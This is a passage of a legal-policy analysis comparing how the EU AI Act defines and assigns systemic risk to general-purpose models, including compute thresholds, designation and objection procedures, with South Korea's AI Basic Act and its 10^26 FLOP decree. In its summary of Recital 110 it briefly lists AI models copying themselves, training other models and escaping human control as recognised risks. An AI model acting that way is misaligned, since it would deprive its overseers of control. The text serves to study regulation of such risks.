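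Observers expected very few models to qualify. *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* (Deutsch, 2023) reported the day after the deal that, according to experts, only GPT-4 would automatically qualify. The same day, law professor Philipp Hacker (2023) named GPT-4, potentially Google's Gemini and perhaps one or two others, and objected that the threshold was too high. Spain's secretary of state Carme Artigas said Mistral would probably escape the rules for now because it was still in the research and development phase.

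Heim and Koessler offer a way to understand the tenfold difference between the American threshold of 10^26 and the European threshold of 10^25. In 2024, the American threshold covered only models beyond the existing frontier, which might have abilities nobody had seen before, so it gave the government advance warning. The European threshold also covered the leading models of the day, some of which already showed early signs of dangerous abilities, so it put duties on products people were already using. The gap was not large by the industry's standards. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, ten times the compute means a model about 3.2 times as large, trained on about 3.2 times as much text. With training compute growing fourfold a year, the leading developers would reach a tenfold increase in about 20 months.

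Clark expected the EU's list to grow faster than its lawmakers had planned. In March 2024 he wrote that very few companies had probably spent $100 million on a single training run, but that many had spent more than $10 million, his estimate for a run at the EU threshold of 10^25 operations. He guessed that Mistral had spent that much on its new Mistral Large model, less than four months after Artigas had said that the company would probably not be covered. By July, Heim and Koessler could name four models above the threshold and thought there might be a handful more. The American start-up Inflection had reported the figure for its Inflection-2 model, and outside estimates placed GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above the threshold.

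## 2024: how the AI Act defines and assigns systemic risk

The AI Act creates only a presumption about a model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) and the procedure in Articles 51 and 52 determine what the Act presumes and how a company can dispute it. These provisions entered into force with the rest of the Act in August 2024.

### The definition, part by part

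Article 3(65) is one long sentence. Taken apart, it defines a systemic risk from general-purpose models as one that

- is specific to their high-impact capabilities;
- has a significant impact on the Union market, meaning the EU's single market;
- has that impact because of the models' reach, or because of negative effects that have occurred or that people can reasonably foresee;
- in the case of negative effects, concerns public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole; and
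- can spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model through the products built on it to their users.

The word "specific" is the hardest part of the definition to interpret. Article 3(64), as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, measures high-impact capabilities against those of "the most advanced general-purpose AI models". On a strict reading, a risk that weaker models also pose would not be systemic. Hardly any risk would then qualify, since most of the risks OpenAI listed for GPT-4 had already appeared in smaller models. Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025), in the draft legal paper *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that it is enough for the most advanced models to make a risk greater. For example, an older model might help someone a little with a chemical or biological weapon, while a leading model might help much more. The EU's later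 Code of Practice treats this risk as systemic, which supports their reading.

Hacker and colleagues also consider a much looser reading, under which leading models' ability to write text and make images counts as a high-impact capability, and every large-scale problem with generated text counts as a systemic risk. They would welcome that result but doubt that the law allows it, because Article 51 ties high-impact capabilities to benchmarks and compute. They are probably right, since nearly every general-purpose model would fall into the upper tier if writing text were enough.

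The definition treats even a grave danger to public health as a reason why a risk affects the Union market, not as enough by itself, which is odd in a law about safety. Hacker and colleagues trace this to the Act's origins in product safety and to its legal basis, Article 114 of the EU's treaty, which allows the EU to harmonize rules for the single market. They object that discrimination can violate people's dignity without much visible effect on trade. But their own analysis suggests that the market requirement is easy to meet. Biased hiring tools keep qualified people out of jobs, biased credit scoring cuts people off from capital, and people who expect unfair treatment may avoid digital services altogether. By that reasoning, almost any large-scale harm affects the market, so this part of the definition probably excludes little.

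A fault in a model can spread along the value chain. If the hospital from the first section connects its note-drafting program to the wrong patient records, the damage is serious but stays in the hospital. But if the underlying model invents drug doses, the same fault can appear in every medical product built on it.

Large-scale discrimination is a hard case for the definition as a whole. Hacker and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether it is worse in advanced models. Some training methods reduce explicit bias in larger models, but a 2024 study found that implicit bias grew with model size in the Llama and GPT families. They conclude that discrimination qualifies, partly because companies use the leading models for more purposes and people trust them more, although they warn in the abstract that it may not. The conclusion is sensible as policy, but it depends on how widely people use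 the models, while Article 3(65) requires a link to the models' capabilities.

For examples of systemic risk, the Act has a recital. The European Commission's text of *Recital 110* begins with major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It then turns to dangers that international discussions had identified:

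- models that make it easier to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons;
- models that help find and exploit weaknesses in software;
- models that control physical systems and interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- loss of control over models that do not follow human intent;
- harmful bias, disinformation and loss of privacy; and
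- a single event that sets off a chain reaction affecting up to "an entire city".

The list is open-ended. According to Recital 110, systemic risk also grows with a model's capabilities and reach, and depends on factors such as its autonomy, its access to tools, how its developer releases it and how easily someone could remove its safeguards. Several of these can change after training. If a developer gives a finished model a web browser and a payment account, or publishes its parameters so that anyone can remove the safeguards, the risk changes even though the training compute stays the same.

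### Two older meanings

The term "systemic risk" comes from finance. Suppose a bank fails and cannot repay three others. Those three sell bonds to raise cash, which lowers bond prices and leaves even banks that never dealt with the failed one holding bonds that are worth less. Frightened depositors withdraw their money from healthy banks too. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, quotes a well-known definition by Kaufman and Scott, who contrast breakdowns of an entire system with "breakdowns in individual parts or components". The risk lies in the links between institutions, so a sound bank can still fail, and a regulator that examined each bank separately would miss the danger.

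EU financial law already dealt with systemic risk in the 1990s. Hacker and colleagues cite a 1998 directive that aimed to reduce it in payment systems. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up the European Systemic Risk Board, whose founding regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the real economy. The AI Act's reference to the Union market resembles this wording, but Hacker and colleagues think the reference suits finance better than AI.

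The Digital Services Act uses the term differently and does not define it. Article 34 gives four categories of risk that very large platforms and search engines must assess:

- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security; and
- negative effects connected with gender-based violence, public health, minors, and physical and mental well-being.

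Under the Digital Services Act, systemic risks can come from the design of a service, including its algorithms, or from how people use it. A recommendation algorithm that shows illegal posts to millions of people may create a systemic risk, although a single illegal post does not. The Act's threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the EU's population, measures only reach. As Hacker and colleagues point out, a platform can therefore pose systemic risks without any advanced technology.

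| | Financial law | Digital Services Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source of risk | Links between institutions | Design and use of a very large service | High-impact capabilities of a model |
| How harm spreads | Through debts, payments and falling prices | Among users, often through recommendations | Into products built on the model |
| Main test for stricter rules | How far others depend on an institution | 45 million monthly users | Capabilities, presumed above 10^25 FLOP |

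The AI Act keeps the ideas of scale and spread from the older meanings of systemic risk, but it attributes the risk to what a single model can do. This leaves out a danger that financial regulators would recognize. Suppose hundreds of lenders use a dozen mid-sized models trained on similar data, and the models all misjudge the same kind of borrower at the same time. The combined effect could be severe, even though none of the models is among the most capable. Hacker and colleagues call this a multi-model risk and argue that a definition based on single models ignores decades of research on how failures interact. Other parts of the Act would still apply, since loan decisions are on its list of high-risk uses, but those rules apply to each system separately.

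Carey also argues that financial systemic risk arises inside the financial system, and economists have well-documented crises to study, while much of the risk from general-purpose AI comes from its contact with society, for example with elections or health care. This makes AI risk more diffuse and harder to measure. That is a fair warning against borrowing the methods of bank supervision, though some items in Recital 110 are concrete. Evaluators can test whether a model finds software vulnerabilities, for example, but its effect on democracy is much harder to isolate.

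### How a model enters the category

The rules apply only to general-purpose models. Models that only forecast the weather are not covered, however much compute their developers used. Under Article 51(1), a general-purpose model falls into the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it.

Article 51(1)(a) requires a model's capabilities to be evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", but doesn't name a benchmark or set a score. Article 51(2) presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities, without requiring a test first. Recital 111, in the European Commission's text, describes compute as "one of the relevant approximations" for capabilities and provides for benchmarks to supplement it. It also states that thresholds should be "strong predictors"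 of a model's capabilities and its systemic risk, a higher standard than Heim and Koessler thought compute could meet.

A model above the threshold is presumed to be among the most capable, but a model below it is not presumed to fall outside that group. The 70-billion-parameter model in the first section, for example, used 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below the threshold. If tests showed that it matched the leading models, it would still meet the condition in Article 51(1)(a) without any decision by the Commission. The European Commission's *General FAQ* nevertheless calls this route the "compute threshold condition" and describes the duty to notify only in terms of compute. A company with a model below the threshold would have to compare it with rivals' models and then volunteer for extra duties, which few are likely to do.

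The Commission can close this gap by designating a model under Article 51(1)(b), if the model has "capabilities or an impact equivalent to" those that meet the capability test. It can act on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that supports enforcement. The alert does not bind it. In either case it must take into account the seven criteria in Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces:

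1. the number of parameters;
2. the quality or size of the training data, for example in tokens;
3. the training compute, or a combination of other measures such as the estimated cost, duration or energy use of training;
4. the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences;
5. benchmarks and evaluations of capabilities, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, its autonomy and scalability, and the tools it can use;
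6. whether the model's reach gives it a high impact on the internal market, which the Act presumes once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it; and
7. the number of registered end users.

The first three criteria overlap heavily. Training compute follows from the numbers of parameters and tokens, so a model that is small on these measures will usually be below the compute threshold too. The stronger arguments for designating a model below 10^25 will come from its capabilities and reach. The European Commission has stated that autonomy or the use of tools can be decisive, which matters for the models behind AI agents, programs that take actions themselves to carry out tasks. Carey complains, correctly, that the annex gives no weights. He also finds it unclear whether the Commission may pick among the criteria, but the Commission "shall take into account" the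 list, so it presumably has to consider all seven. His figure of one million for end users is not in the annex.

The threshold of 10,000 business users creates a presumption only about market impact, and it is uncertain whether reach alone could justify a designation. Suppose 12,000 European companies use an ageing model that is well behind the leaders. The words "or an impact" in Article 51(1)(b) suggest that the Commission could designate it, and Recital 111 also treats significant market impact as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as specific to those capabilities, which this model lacks. Hacker and colleagues think this definition also limits the annex's criteria, although the words "or an impact" would then add almost nothing. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question authoritatively. Until it does, the Commission would be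 legally safer designating a model for its capabilities.

### Notification, objections and reassessment

*Article 52* requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, after its model meets the capability condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". For large training runs, the provider usually knows before the model meets the condition. For example, a company that has booked 10,000 H100 chips for three months to train a general-purpose model for the EU market will reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over three weeks, at the rate worked out in the first section. The company knows this on the first day, so its deadline falls before the model crosses the threshold. If a provider does not notify the Commission and the Commission learns of the model in some other way, it may designate the model as having systemic risk.

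The provider can object in the same notification. It must show that its model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. According to the European Commission, a provider can argue that the model is less capable than its training compute suggests, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. A company whose large training run went badly might make the first argument by showing poor benchmark results. The second is harder, because the company would have to show that a model as capable as the leading models could not cause the kinds of harm in Article 3(65).

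The provider bears the burden of proof throughout. If its arguments are not good enough, the Commission "shall reject" them. An objection doesn't suspend the extra duties, which include evaluating the model, reducing systemic risks and reporting serious incidents. If the Commission accepts the arguments, these duties end when it informs the provider. If it rejects them, the duties apply from the moment the model met the compute threshold, so a provider that stops safety work while it waits for an answer takes a considerable legal risk.

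If the Commission has designated a model, its provider may request a reassessment of the designation after six months, giving objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission keeps the designation, the provider must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 has no matching procedure for a model that entered the category through its capabilities or compute, although such a model also falls behind its rivals over time. The Commission must publish and update a list of all systemic-risk models while protecting trade secrets.

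### Changing the threshold

The Commission can change the figure of 10^25 without a new law. Under Article 51(3), it "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the thresholds, and to add benchmarks and indicators, when this is necessary to reflect the state of the art. Delegated acts let the Commission amend or supplement non-essential parts of a law. The word "shall" makes updating a duty, but the Commission judges when an update is necessary. Article 51(3) lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for an update but doesn't specify a direction, so the Commission could raise or lower the figure. It can also revise the criteria in Annex XIII by delegated act.

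The AI Omnibus of July 2026 reworded the general rules on delegated acts in Article 97, mainly to add new powers elsewhere in the Act. It kept the powers over the threshold and the annex, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. These powers run for five years from 1 August 2024 and renew automatically for further five-year periods unless Parliament or the Council objects. Either institution can also revoke them at any time. Either can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period that either can extend by another three. This process is much quicker than the negotiations of 2023.

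The Omnibus did not change the systemic-risk rules. Its changes to Article 3 concern safety components and the size of companies, not the definitions of general-purpose models, high-impact capabilities or systemic risk. Articles 51 and 52 have no amendment marks in the European Commission's consolidated text of 27 July 2026. Almost two years after the Act entered into force, the Commission had not yet used its power to change the threshold. Carey had expected it to do so often, because training compute was growing so fast.

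### Does the law find a risk or assign a status?

If a company builds the most capable model in the world and thorough testing finds nothing dangerous, does the model present a systemic risk under the AI Act?

There is a good case that the most advanced model poses systemic risk under the Act simply because of its rank. As the most advanced model, it has high-impact capabilities by definition. Article 51(1) provides that a model "shall be classified" as posing systemic risk if it meets any of the conditions, and high-impact capabilities are one of them. Recital 111 gives the reason, which is that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. The European Commission's page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* fits this reading, since it refers to the regulated group simply as "the most advanced models". Carey calls the definition recursive because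 the leading models set the standard by which they are judged. He argues that systemic risk has become a stand-in for uncertainty about what these models might do, and that the threshold doesn't specify which harms the law is meant to prevent.

Hacker and colleagues argue the opposite, that high-impact capabilities are necessary for classification but not sufficient. Article 3(65) also requires a significant impact and the potential to spread, and these elements would be pointless if rank alone determined classification. The right to object in Article 52(2) supports their reading. It lets a provider whose model meets the capability condition show that the model "does not present, due to its specific characteristics, systemic risks", which would be impossible if high capabilities and systemic risk were the same thing.

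Hacker and colleagues have the better argument about the wording, because their reading gives every provision some effect. In practice, though, the extra duties begin before anyone has to identify a danger, and a provider that objects has to show that its model does not pose systemic risks, which is hard to do with current tests. The classification is best understood as a decision about which companies must look for systemic risks. This is close to the "initial filter" that Heim and Koessler recommended, and it partly answers Carey's complaint, since a filter does not have to describe the harm. The name "model with systemic risk" is still misleading, because the law treats such a model as risky only until its provider shows otherwise.

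Because the standard is relative, the result also depends on when a model is assessed. If "the most advanced" means the leading models at the time, a model can drop out of the group when competitors release better ones. Hacker and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could lose its status within months even if its users, its place in other companies' products and its capacity for harm stayed the same. The model might even become less safe as its developer moved staff to newer work. Hacker and colleagues would rather fix the level at roughly that of August 2024 and raise it only slightly over time. The Commission's guidelines reject a fixed level. One good reason to do so is that the abilities of the best models of 2024 will become ordinary as training methods improve, and a fixed level would eventually cover small developers whom lawmakers wanted to spare.

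Hacker and colleagues also propose a more thorough fix, separating the definition of systemic risk from the choice of whom to regulate. The Act would define systemic risk by the scale and spread of possible harm, regardless of the model's age or rank. A separate rule would state which models carry the extra duties. Lawmakers could openly base that rule on compute, test results or company size, for practical reasons such as sparing small firms. An old model embedded in thousands of products could then pose a systemic risk under the Act even if lawmakers decided not to regulate its provider. This would be clearer than the present text, but the Commission could not make the change alone because its delegated powers do not cover the definitions in Article 3.

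## 2024 to January 2026: how Korea came to regulate high-performance AI

On 21 May 2024, the day the Council gave the EU's AI Act its final approval, South Korea and the United Kingdom opened an international summit on AI in Seoul. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, including OpenAI, Google and the Korean firms Samsung Electronics and Naver. They promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models throughout each model's life cycle, to decide in advance which severe risks they would not accept, and to stop developing or releasing a model if they could not keep its risks within those limits. These promises were not legally binding, and Korea did not yet have a general AI law that could make them so.

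### From 19 bills to one law

Korean lawmakers had been trying to pass a comprehensive AI law since 2021. That year's bill was the first of its kind in the Asia-Pacific region, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*, but it had not passed when the country elected a new National Assembly in April 2024. Members of the new Assembly began introducing their own bills in June, and a subcommittee merged them in November. *AI 기본법 제정안 국회 본회의 통과* (2024), a summary by the Korean law firm Shin & Kim, lists 19 of the bills: 12 from the opposition, five from the governing party and two from members of both.

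The Assembly passed the merged bill on 26 December 2024, about three weeks after President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law and 12 days after the Assembly had impeached him. IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI* (2025) reports that the bill still had overwhelming support from both sides. The science minister, Yoo Sang-im, called its enactment "not the end but the beginning", according to Asia Economy's *"Not the End but the Beginning" AI Basic Act Passed*. The Act imposed safety duties on very large AI above a compute threshold, but a later decree still had to set the figure.

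Korea had less reason than the EU to regulate all of AI in one law. The EU wanted to prevent 27 countries from writing different rules for a single market, a problem Korea did not have. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, nevertheless finds that Korea modeled its Act on the EU's but made it less strict. It did so, he argues, because MSIT wanted to legislate quickly and extend its authority to AI, and had to win over citizens' groups and progressive lawmakers who favored strict safeguards. Korea also drew on Canada, taking the term "high-impact AI" from a Canadian bill that expired in January 2025 without becoming law. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, is not a neutral source, since he argued before the Act took effect that it needed amending. But his account of MSIT is unflattering even though the ministry funds his research.

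The government promulgated the Act on 21 January 2025 and had a year to fill in the details. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* (2025) describes four layers: the Act, the Enforcement Decree, ministerial notices that specify how to comply, and non-binding guidelines with examples and forms. Lee reports that MSIT had planned to publish a draft decree by the end of June but missed the date. The draft appeared on 8 September, after more than 70 rounds of consultation, and the draft notices and guidelines followed nine days later. On 12 November, MSIT gave formal public notice of a revised draft decree and opened it for comments until 22 December.

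The political climate had changed by then. The EU was proposing to delay its rules for high-risk systems, and the Korean government wanted Korea to become one of the world's top three AI powers. Park argues that MSIT responded by narrowing the law through its detailed rules, without asking the Assembly to amend it. The president signed the decree on 21 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026), and both the Act and the decree took effect the next day. Companies had a year to study the Act but only a day to study the final decree, although the September draft already contained the figure of 10^26.

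### Three regulated groups

The AI Basic Act puts duties on companies for three kinds of AI:

- High-impact AI is AI in listed sensitive fields, such as hiring or energy supply. Companies must manage its risks, explain its results, protect users and keep people in charge of it (Articles 33 to 35).
- Generative AI produces text, sound, images or other output by imitating the data it learned from. Companies must tell users that they are dealing with AI and label what it produces (Article 31).
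- High-performance AI is AI that developers trained with a very large amount of computation. Companies must manage its risks and respond to safety incidents (Article 32).

High-performance AI is the only group that depends on how developers built the system. A hospital's diagnostic program counts as high-impact AI because of where doctors use it, and an image generator counts as generative AI because of what it makes.

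High-performance AI also drew the least attention from observers at first. The Act defines "high-impact AI" and "generative AI" in Article 2 but does not define "high-performance AI", a term that Lee traces to the draft decree. In December 2024, Shin & Kim described the Act as covering high-impact and generative AI, and called the systems in Article 32 "large-scale AI". The Future of Privacy Forum left the Article 32 duties out of its list of the law's key features, though it explained them further down.

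### What Article 32 requires

Article 32 applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches the level set by the decree. The company responsible for such a system must

1. identify, assess and mitigate risks throughout the AI life cycle;
2. set up a risk management system to monitor AI-related safety incidents and respond to them; and
3. submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT.

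The life cycle runs from a system's design to its retirement, so the duties continue after release. Eichen, a lawyer, has summarized in English what the guidelines expect at each step. To identify risks, a developer should draw on research, past incidents and red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make the system misbehave. It should look for errors, bias, security flaws and opportunities for misuse, and update its findings every quarter. To assess the risks, the developer should consider how severe, likely and frequent each risk is and how well it can be managed. The assessors should be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. To mitigate the risks, the developer should address the most severe and likely ones first, require stricter internal approval for larger risks, and then repeat the assessment to see whether the measures worked.

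The duty to handle safety incidents applies to events that significantly affect life, safety, basic rights or public safety. Eichen's examples include a loss of control over the system, a major malfunction, harmful or illegal output and the exposure of sensitive personal data. The developer should decide beforehand what counts as an incident, watch for early signs and appoint a team to respond. A separate notice, still a draft in 2026, covers the deadlines for reporting incidents to the minister.

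These duties resemble the promises that companies had made in Seoul, but they omit one. Article 32 does not require a developer to stop if it cannot reduce a severe risk to an acceptable level, and it does not define such a level. The minister can investigate a company and order it to correct or halt a violation, but a developer that has assessed a danger, taken some measures against it and reported honestly has a good argument that it has complied.

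According to Eichen, the duties fall on the developer that trained the AI, not on companies that merely use it in their services. A downstream company can become responsible if it substantially changes the system, for example by altering its architecture, fine-tuning it in a way that changes its scope or risks, or combining it with high-impact AI. The duties also apply to foreign developers whose AI affects the Korean market or users in Korea. A large foreign developer without an office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative, who submits the Article 32 results on its behalf. AI used only for national defense or security is exempt.

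The Act does not name the kind of risk that Article 32 addresses. In the Ministry of Science and ICT's official English contents list, the article is headed "Obligation to ensure AI safety", and no heading in the Act contains "systemic risk" or an equivalent. The term is also absent from the definitions in Article 2, which ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) lists in a table. Some commentators use the term anyway, including Eichen, who describes high-performance AI as systems whose operation "may pose systemic risk". The shorthand is convenient for readers who know EU law, but it suggests a shared legal concept that the Korean Act does not contain.

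### The decree's three conditions

Training compute is only one of three conditions in the Enforcement Decree. 김 (2026), in *프런티어 AI, 규제 틀 안으로…안전관리 의무화 확산*, an article in the technology newspaper ZDNet Korea, lists them and stresses that a system must meet them all:

- Compute: the developer used at least 10^26 operations in total to train the system.
- Technology: the system applies the most advanced AI technology.
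- Risk: there is concern that the system could have broad and serious effects on life, physical safety and basic rights.

The technology and risk conditions were first set out in the draft safety notice, which ranks below the decree. The September draft of the decree set the figure of 10^26 and, as Chambers reports, required a system to also meet conditions that the minister would announce in view of technical progress and the degree of risk. In October, CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, asked MSIT to move those conditions into the decree to make the law more certain. They were still in the draft notice on 22 December, when the software industry's main lobby group quoted them from it. 김 describes all three as conditions of the decree, so MSIT seems to have accepted the suggestion before the law took effect.

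A system must meet all three conditions to fall under Article 32, so one below the 10^26 FLOP threshold cannot qualify by another route. A model trained with 8 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt even if it were the most capable in the world. MSIT could include it only by changing the threshold because, unlike the Commission, it has no power to designate a model that falls below it. Baker Botts' summary of the September drafts can suggest otherwise, since it describes the duties as covering systems above 10^26 FLOP "or otherwise designated as frontier/high-risk".

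The compute condition is the easiest to check. MSIT's draft guidelines offer several ways to work out total compute, including a theoretical estimate and a calculation from hardware logs, which resemble the two methods in the European Commission's guidelines.

The technology condition is relative, because the draft notice referred to the most advanced of the technologies "currently" in use in AI systems. If a developer trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and its rivals then move on to better methods, the model will still meet the compute condition but may no longer meet the technology condition. The EU's definition of high-impact capabilities raises the same question of timing because it also refers to the most advanced models, but it compares what models can do rather than the technology they use. Under the Korean wording, a model built with slightly dated methods and a huge amount of compute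 might match the leading models on every test, and it could still be unclear whether its technology is the most advanced.

The risk condition comes closest to the EU's idea of systemic risk, because both cover serious and widespread harm to safety and basic rights.

| | AI Act, Article 3(65) | Korean decree, risk condition |
|---|---|---|
| What is at stake | Public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole | Life, physical safety and basic rights |
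| Scale | Significant impact that can spread at scale | Broad and serious effects |
| Effect on the market | Required | Not required |
| Source of the risk | High-impact capabilities of a general-purpose model | Not specified |
| Place in the law | Above 10^25 FLOP, duties apply unless the provider shows that the risk is absent | Duties apply only if this condition and the other two hold |

Most of the wording of the risk condition comes from Korea's own definition of high-impact AI, which also refers to life, physical safety and basic rights. The main addition is the word "broad", which addresses scale more simply than the EU's phrase about the value chain. The Korean wording has no direct equivalent of harm to "society as a whole". An AI-driven disinformation campaign that damaged trust in elections would therefore fit more easily under the EU's definition, although in Korea one could argue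 that it affected the right to vote.

The Korean risk condition is also broader than the EU's definition in one respect, because it is not limited to general-purpose models. A developer that used more than 10^26 FLOP to train a model solely for designing proteins could fall under Article 32 if the model could help someone make a dangerous virus. The EU's systemic-risk rules would apply only if the model counted as general-purpose.

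The last row of the table matters most in practice, because a large training run is enough to start the duties in the EU but not under the Korean decree. In Korea, someone must first conclude that the system could have broad and serious effects, and by Eichen's account this seems to be the developer's own task, at least initially. But identifying a system's risks is the first duty in Article 32, so the duty to look for risks depends partly on already knowing about them. A careless developer can reason that it has no duty to look because it knows of no such risk, though a careful one will assess its system anyway. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute to decide which models developers must examine, whereas the Korean test also depends on part of what that examination would find.

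It is also debatable whether the decree implements the Act as intended. Article 32 has the decree set a training-compute threshold and, on a plain reading, covers every system above it. The decree sets three conditions instead of one, so it covers fewer systems. This is an example of the narrowing by rulemaking that Park describes, and the companies that benefit have no reason to challenge it.

### Why 10^26?

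In its November 2025 press release, the Ministry of Science and ICT said it based the figure on regulatory trends abroad, "such as the U.S. 10 to the 26th power standard", and on progress in AI technology. An attachment mentions the EU's threshold of 10^25 and California's of 10^26, so the ministry knew of both and chose the higher one.

Korea adopted the American threshold of 10^26, but when MSIT first published the figure on 8 September 2025, no American law in force used it for general AI models. President Trump had already revoked the executive order that introduced it, and California's governor had not yet signed SB 53. The governor signed three weeks later, and by November MSIT could cite the California act as a precedent. The choice was still prudent for trade, because most companies likely to reach the threshold were American and would have found it harder to object to a number from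 their own country.

Technical progress is a weaker reason, since it can justify either a higher or a lower threshold. The ministry did not say in the release which effect it had in mind, but its choice of the higher figure suggests that it was thinking mainly of ever larger training runs.

The decree's general aim explains the choice better than either reason. According to the release, the ministry "focused on promoting rather than regulating" and kept requirements to the minimum necessary. *A Closer Look At Korea's Foundational AI Act* (Jeon, 2025) notes that the government explicitly committed to "minimum regulation". A government with that aim would naturally choose the highest threshold that another jurisdiction had used.

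According to Jie, MSIT told reporters in January 2026 that it believed no existing model, in Korea or abroad, met all three conditions. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP may already have existed, since MSIT could have considered it outdated or not dangerous enough. Jie does not report the ministry's reasoning on any particular model.

Officials at the same time described the safety duties for frontier AI as a world first. That is hard to accept, because the EU's duties for systemic-risk models had applied since August 2025 and the Commission had published guidelines on them before that. Jie's explanation is that the EU regulates applications while Korea uses technical thresholds, but the AI Act also has a compute threshold. Korea has a more plausible claim to be the first country to put such duties into a national law, since the EU is not a country and SB 53 is a US state law, although the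 Korean duties applied to no one at the start.

### The debate over the draft decree

Three groups close to the technology industry criticized the compute threshold in the autumn of 2025. ITIF, a think tank in Washington, wrote that compute "is not a reliable predictor of risk" and wanted the Assembly to remove the threshold from Article 32. It proposed that Korea's AI safety institute, which the government set up in November 2024, instead test AI systems already in use in sensitive sectors, monitor failures and publish the results. These tests would produce better evidence about everyday harm than a compute threshold can, but they would come too late to prevent harm soon after a release.

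CCIA called compute a "flawed and increasingly outdated proxy for risk" and gave the example of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was cheap to train for its abilities. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula in the first section gives a training compute of about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is about 3% of the Korean threshold and a third of the EU's. CCIA considered it comparable to models that Korea would regulate, but MSIT later said that there were no such models, which weakens the comparison. Still, CCIA is right that a developer with efficient methods can build a very capable model with far less than 10^26 FLOP.

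The fullest criticism of the November draft came from BSA, the software industry's lobby group, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, in its comment *「인공지능 발전과 신뢰 기반 조성 등에 관한 기본법」 시행령(안)* (2025). BSA argued that training compute does not correlate directly with a model's risk, and that the government would have to keep revising the threshold, which would make planning difficult, especially for smaller firms. It also accused the draft of assuming that any model with a heavy compute load is dangerous. That describes the EU's presumption better than the Korean rule, which includes conditions on technology and risk so that compute alone does not decide the matter. BSA quoted these conditions in its own comment. Smaller firms also had little reason to worry about changes in the threshold, since a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs tens of millions of dollars.

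BSA made a stronger case for a procedure that would let a developer submit test results to show that its model did not pose a broad and serious risk. The EU has one in Article 52. In Korea, a company that is unsure whether its product is high-impact AI can ask MSIT, which normally answers within 30 days. The Korean Act has no such procedure for Article 32, although "broad and serious" is at least as hard to judge as "high-impact".

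BSA and CCIA wanted the duties to apply to models instead of systems. CCIA warned that companies would otherwise have to repeat the same risk assessment for every system built on one model. MSIT kept the word "system", but the guidelines deal with much of the problem by placing the duties on the developer that trained the AI. CCIA also wanted to exclude every fine-tuned version of a covered model. That would have gone too far, because fine-tuning can add dangerous abilities or remove safeguards. The guidelines more sensibly make a company responsible if its fine-tuning changes the scope or risks of the system.

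CCIA's last objection was that a compute threshold would burden American companies while sparing Korean and Chinese competitors, which might break Korea's commitments under World Trade Organization rules and its trade agreement with the United States. However, the threshold does not mention nationality, and it is ten times as high as the EU's. CCIA also conceded that the duties themselves were "not onerous" and in line with what companies already did voluntarily.

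Companies also complained that the law was unclear and that they had too little time to prepare. BSA asked the government to suspend Articles 31 to 36, because delaying only the fines would still leave companies with duties they did not understand. In a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups, which Lee cites, 98% did not feel ready to comply. This was a problem for the Act as a whole but hardly for Article 32, because start-ups were worried about labels and high-impact AI, and almost none of them could afford to train a model near the threshold.

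MSIT would finalize the decree largely as drafted and manage it flexibly, according to MLex's *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*. It offered notices and guidelines, a support desk and a grace period for fines to companies that found the duties unclear. MSIT did not publish a detailed defense of compute as a measure of risk. The decree partly addresses criticism of that measure through its conditions on technology and risk, which were meant to exclude large systems that are harmless.

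This answer to industry strengthened the opposite complaint. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *S Korea draft decree for AI basic act spark backlash* (2025) reports that civil society groups called the regulation "virtually non-existent", and many critics considered the scope of the safety duties far too narrow. According to Lee, Korea's human rights commission warned that the decree's vague wording would leave gaps and loopholes. Even Min, a privacy lawyer who advises companies, thought the September draft sounded tougher than it was (*South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*).

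These critics were right about the immediate effect of Article 32, since MSIT itself said that no model qualified. Kim Kyeong-man, the deputy minister responsible for AI policy, did not really dispute this. He told reporters that the law had passed not because it was perfect but "because we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going", and that its purpose was to let people use AI with a sense of trust. This defense has some merit, because the threshold is in a decree that the government can change without a new act, and training runs that were exceptional in 2026 may become common. But a system above the threshold falls under Article 32 only if its technology is still among the most advanced and someone judges its risks to be broad and serious.

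## 2025: which systemic risks the EU names and what providers must do

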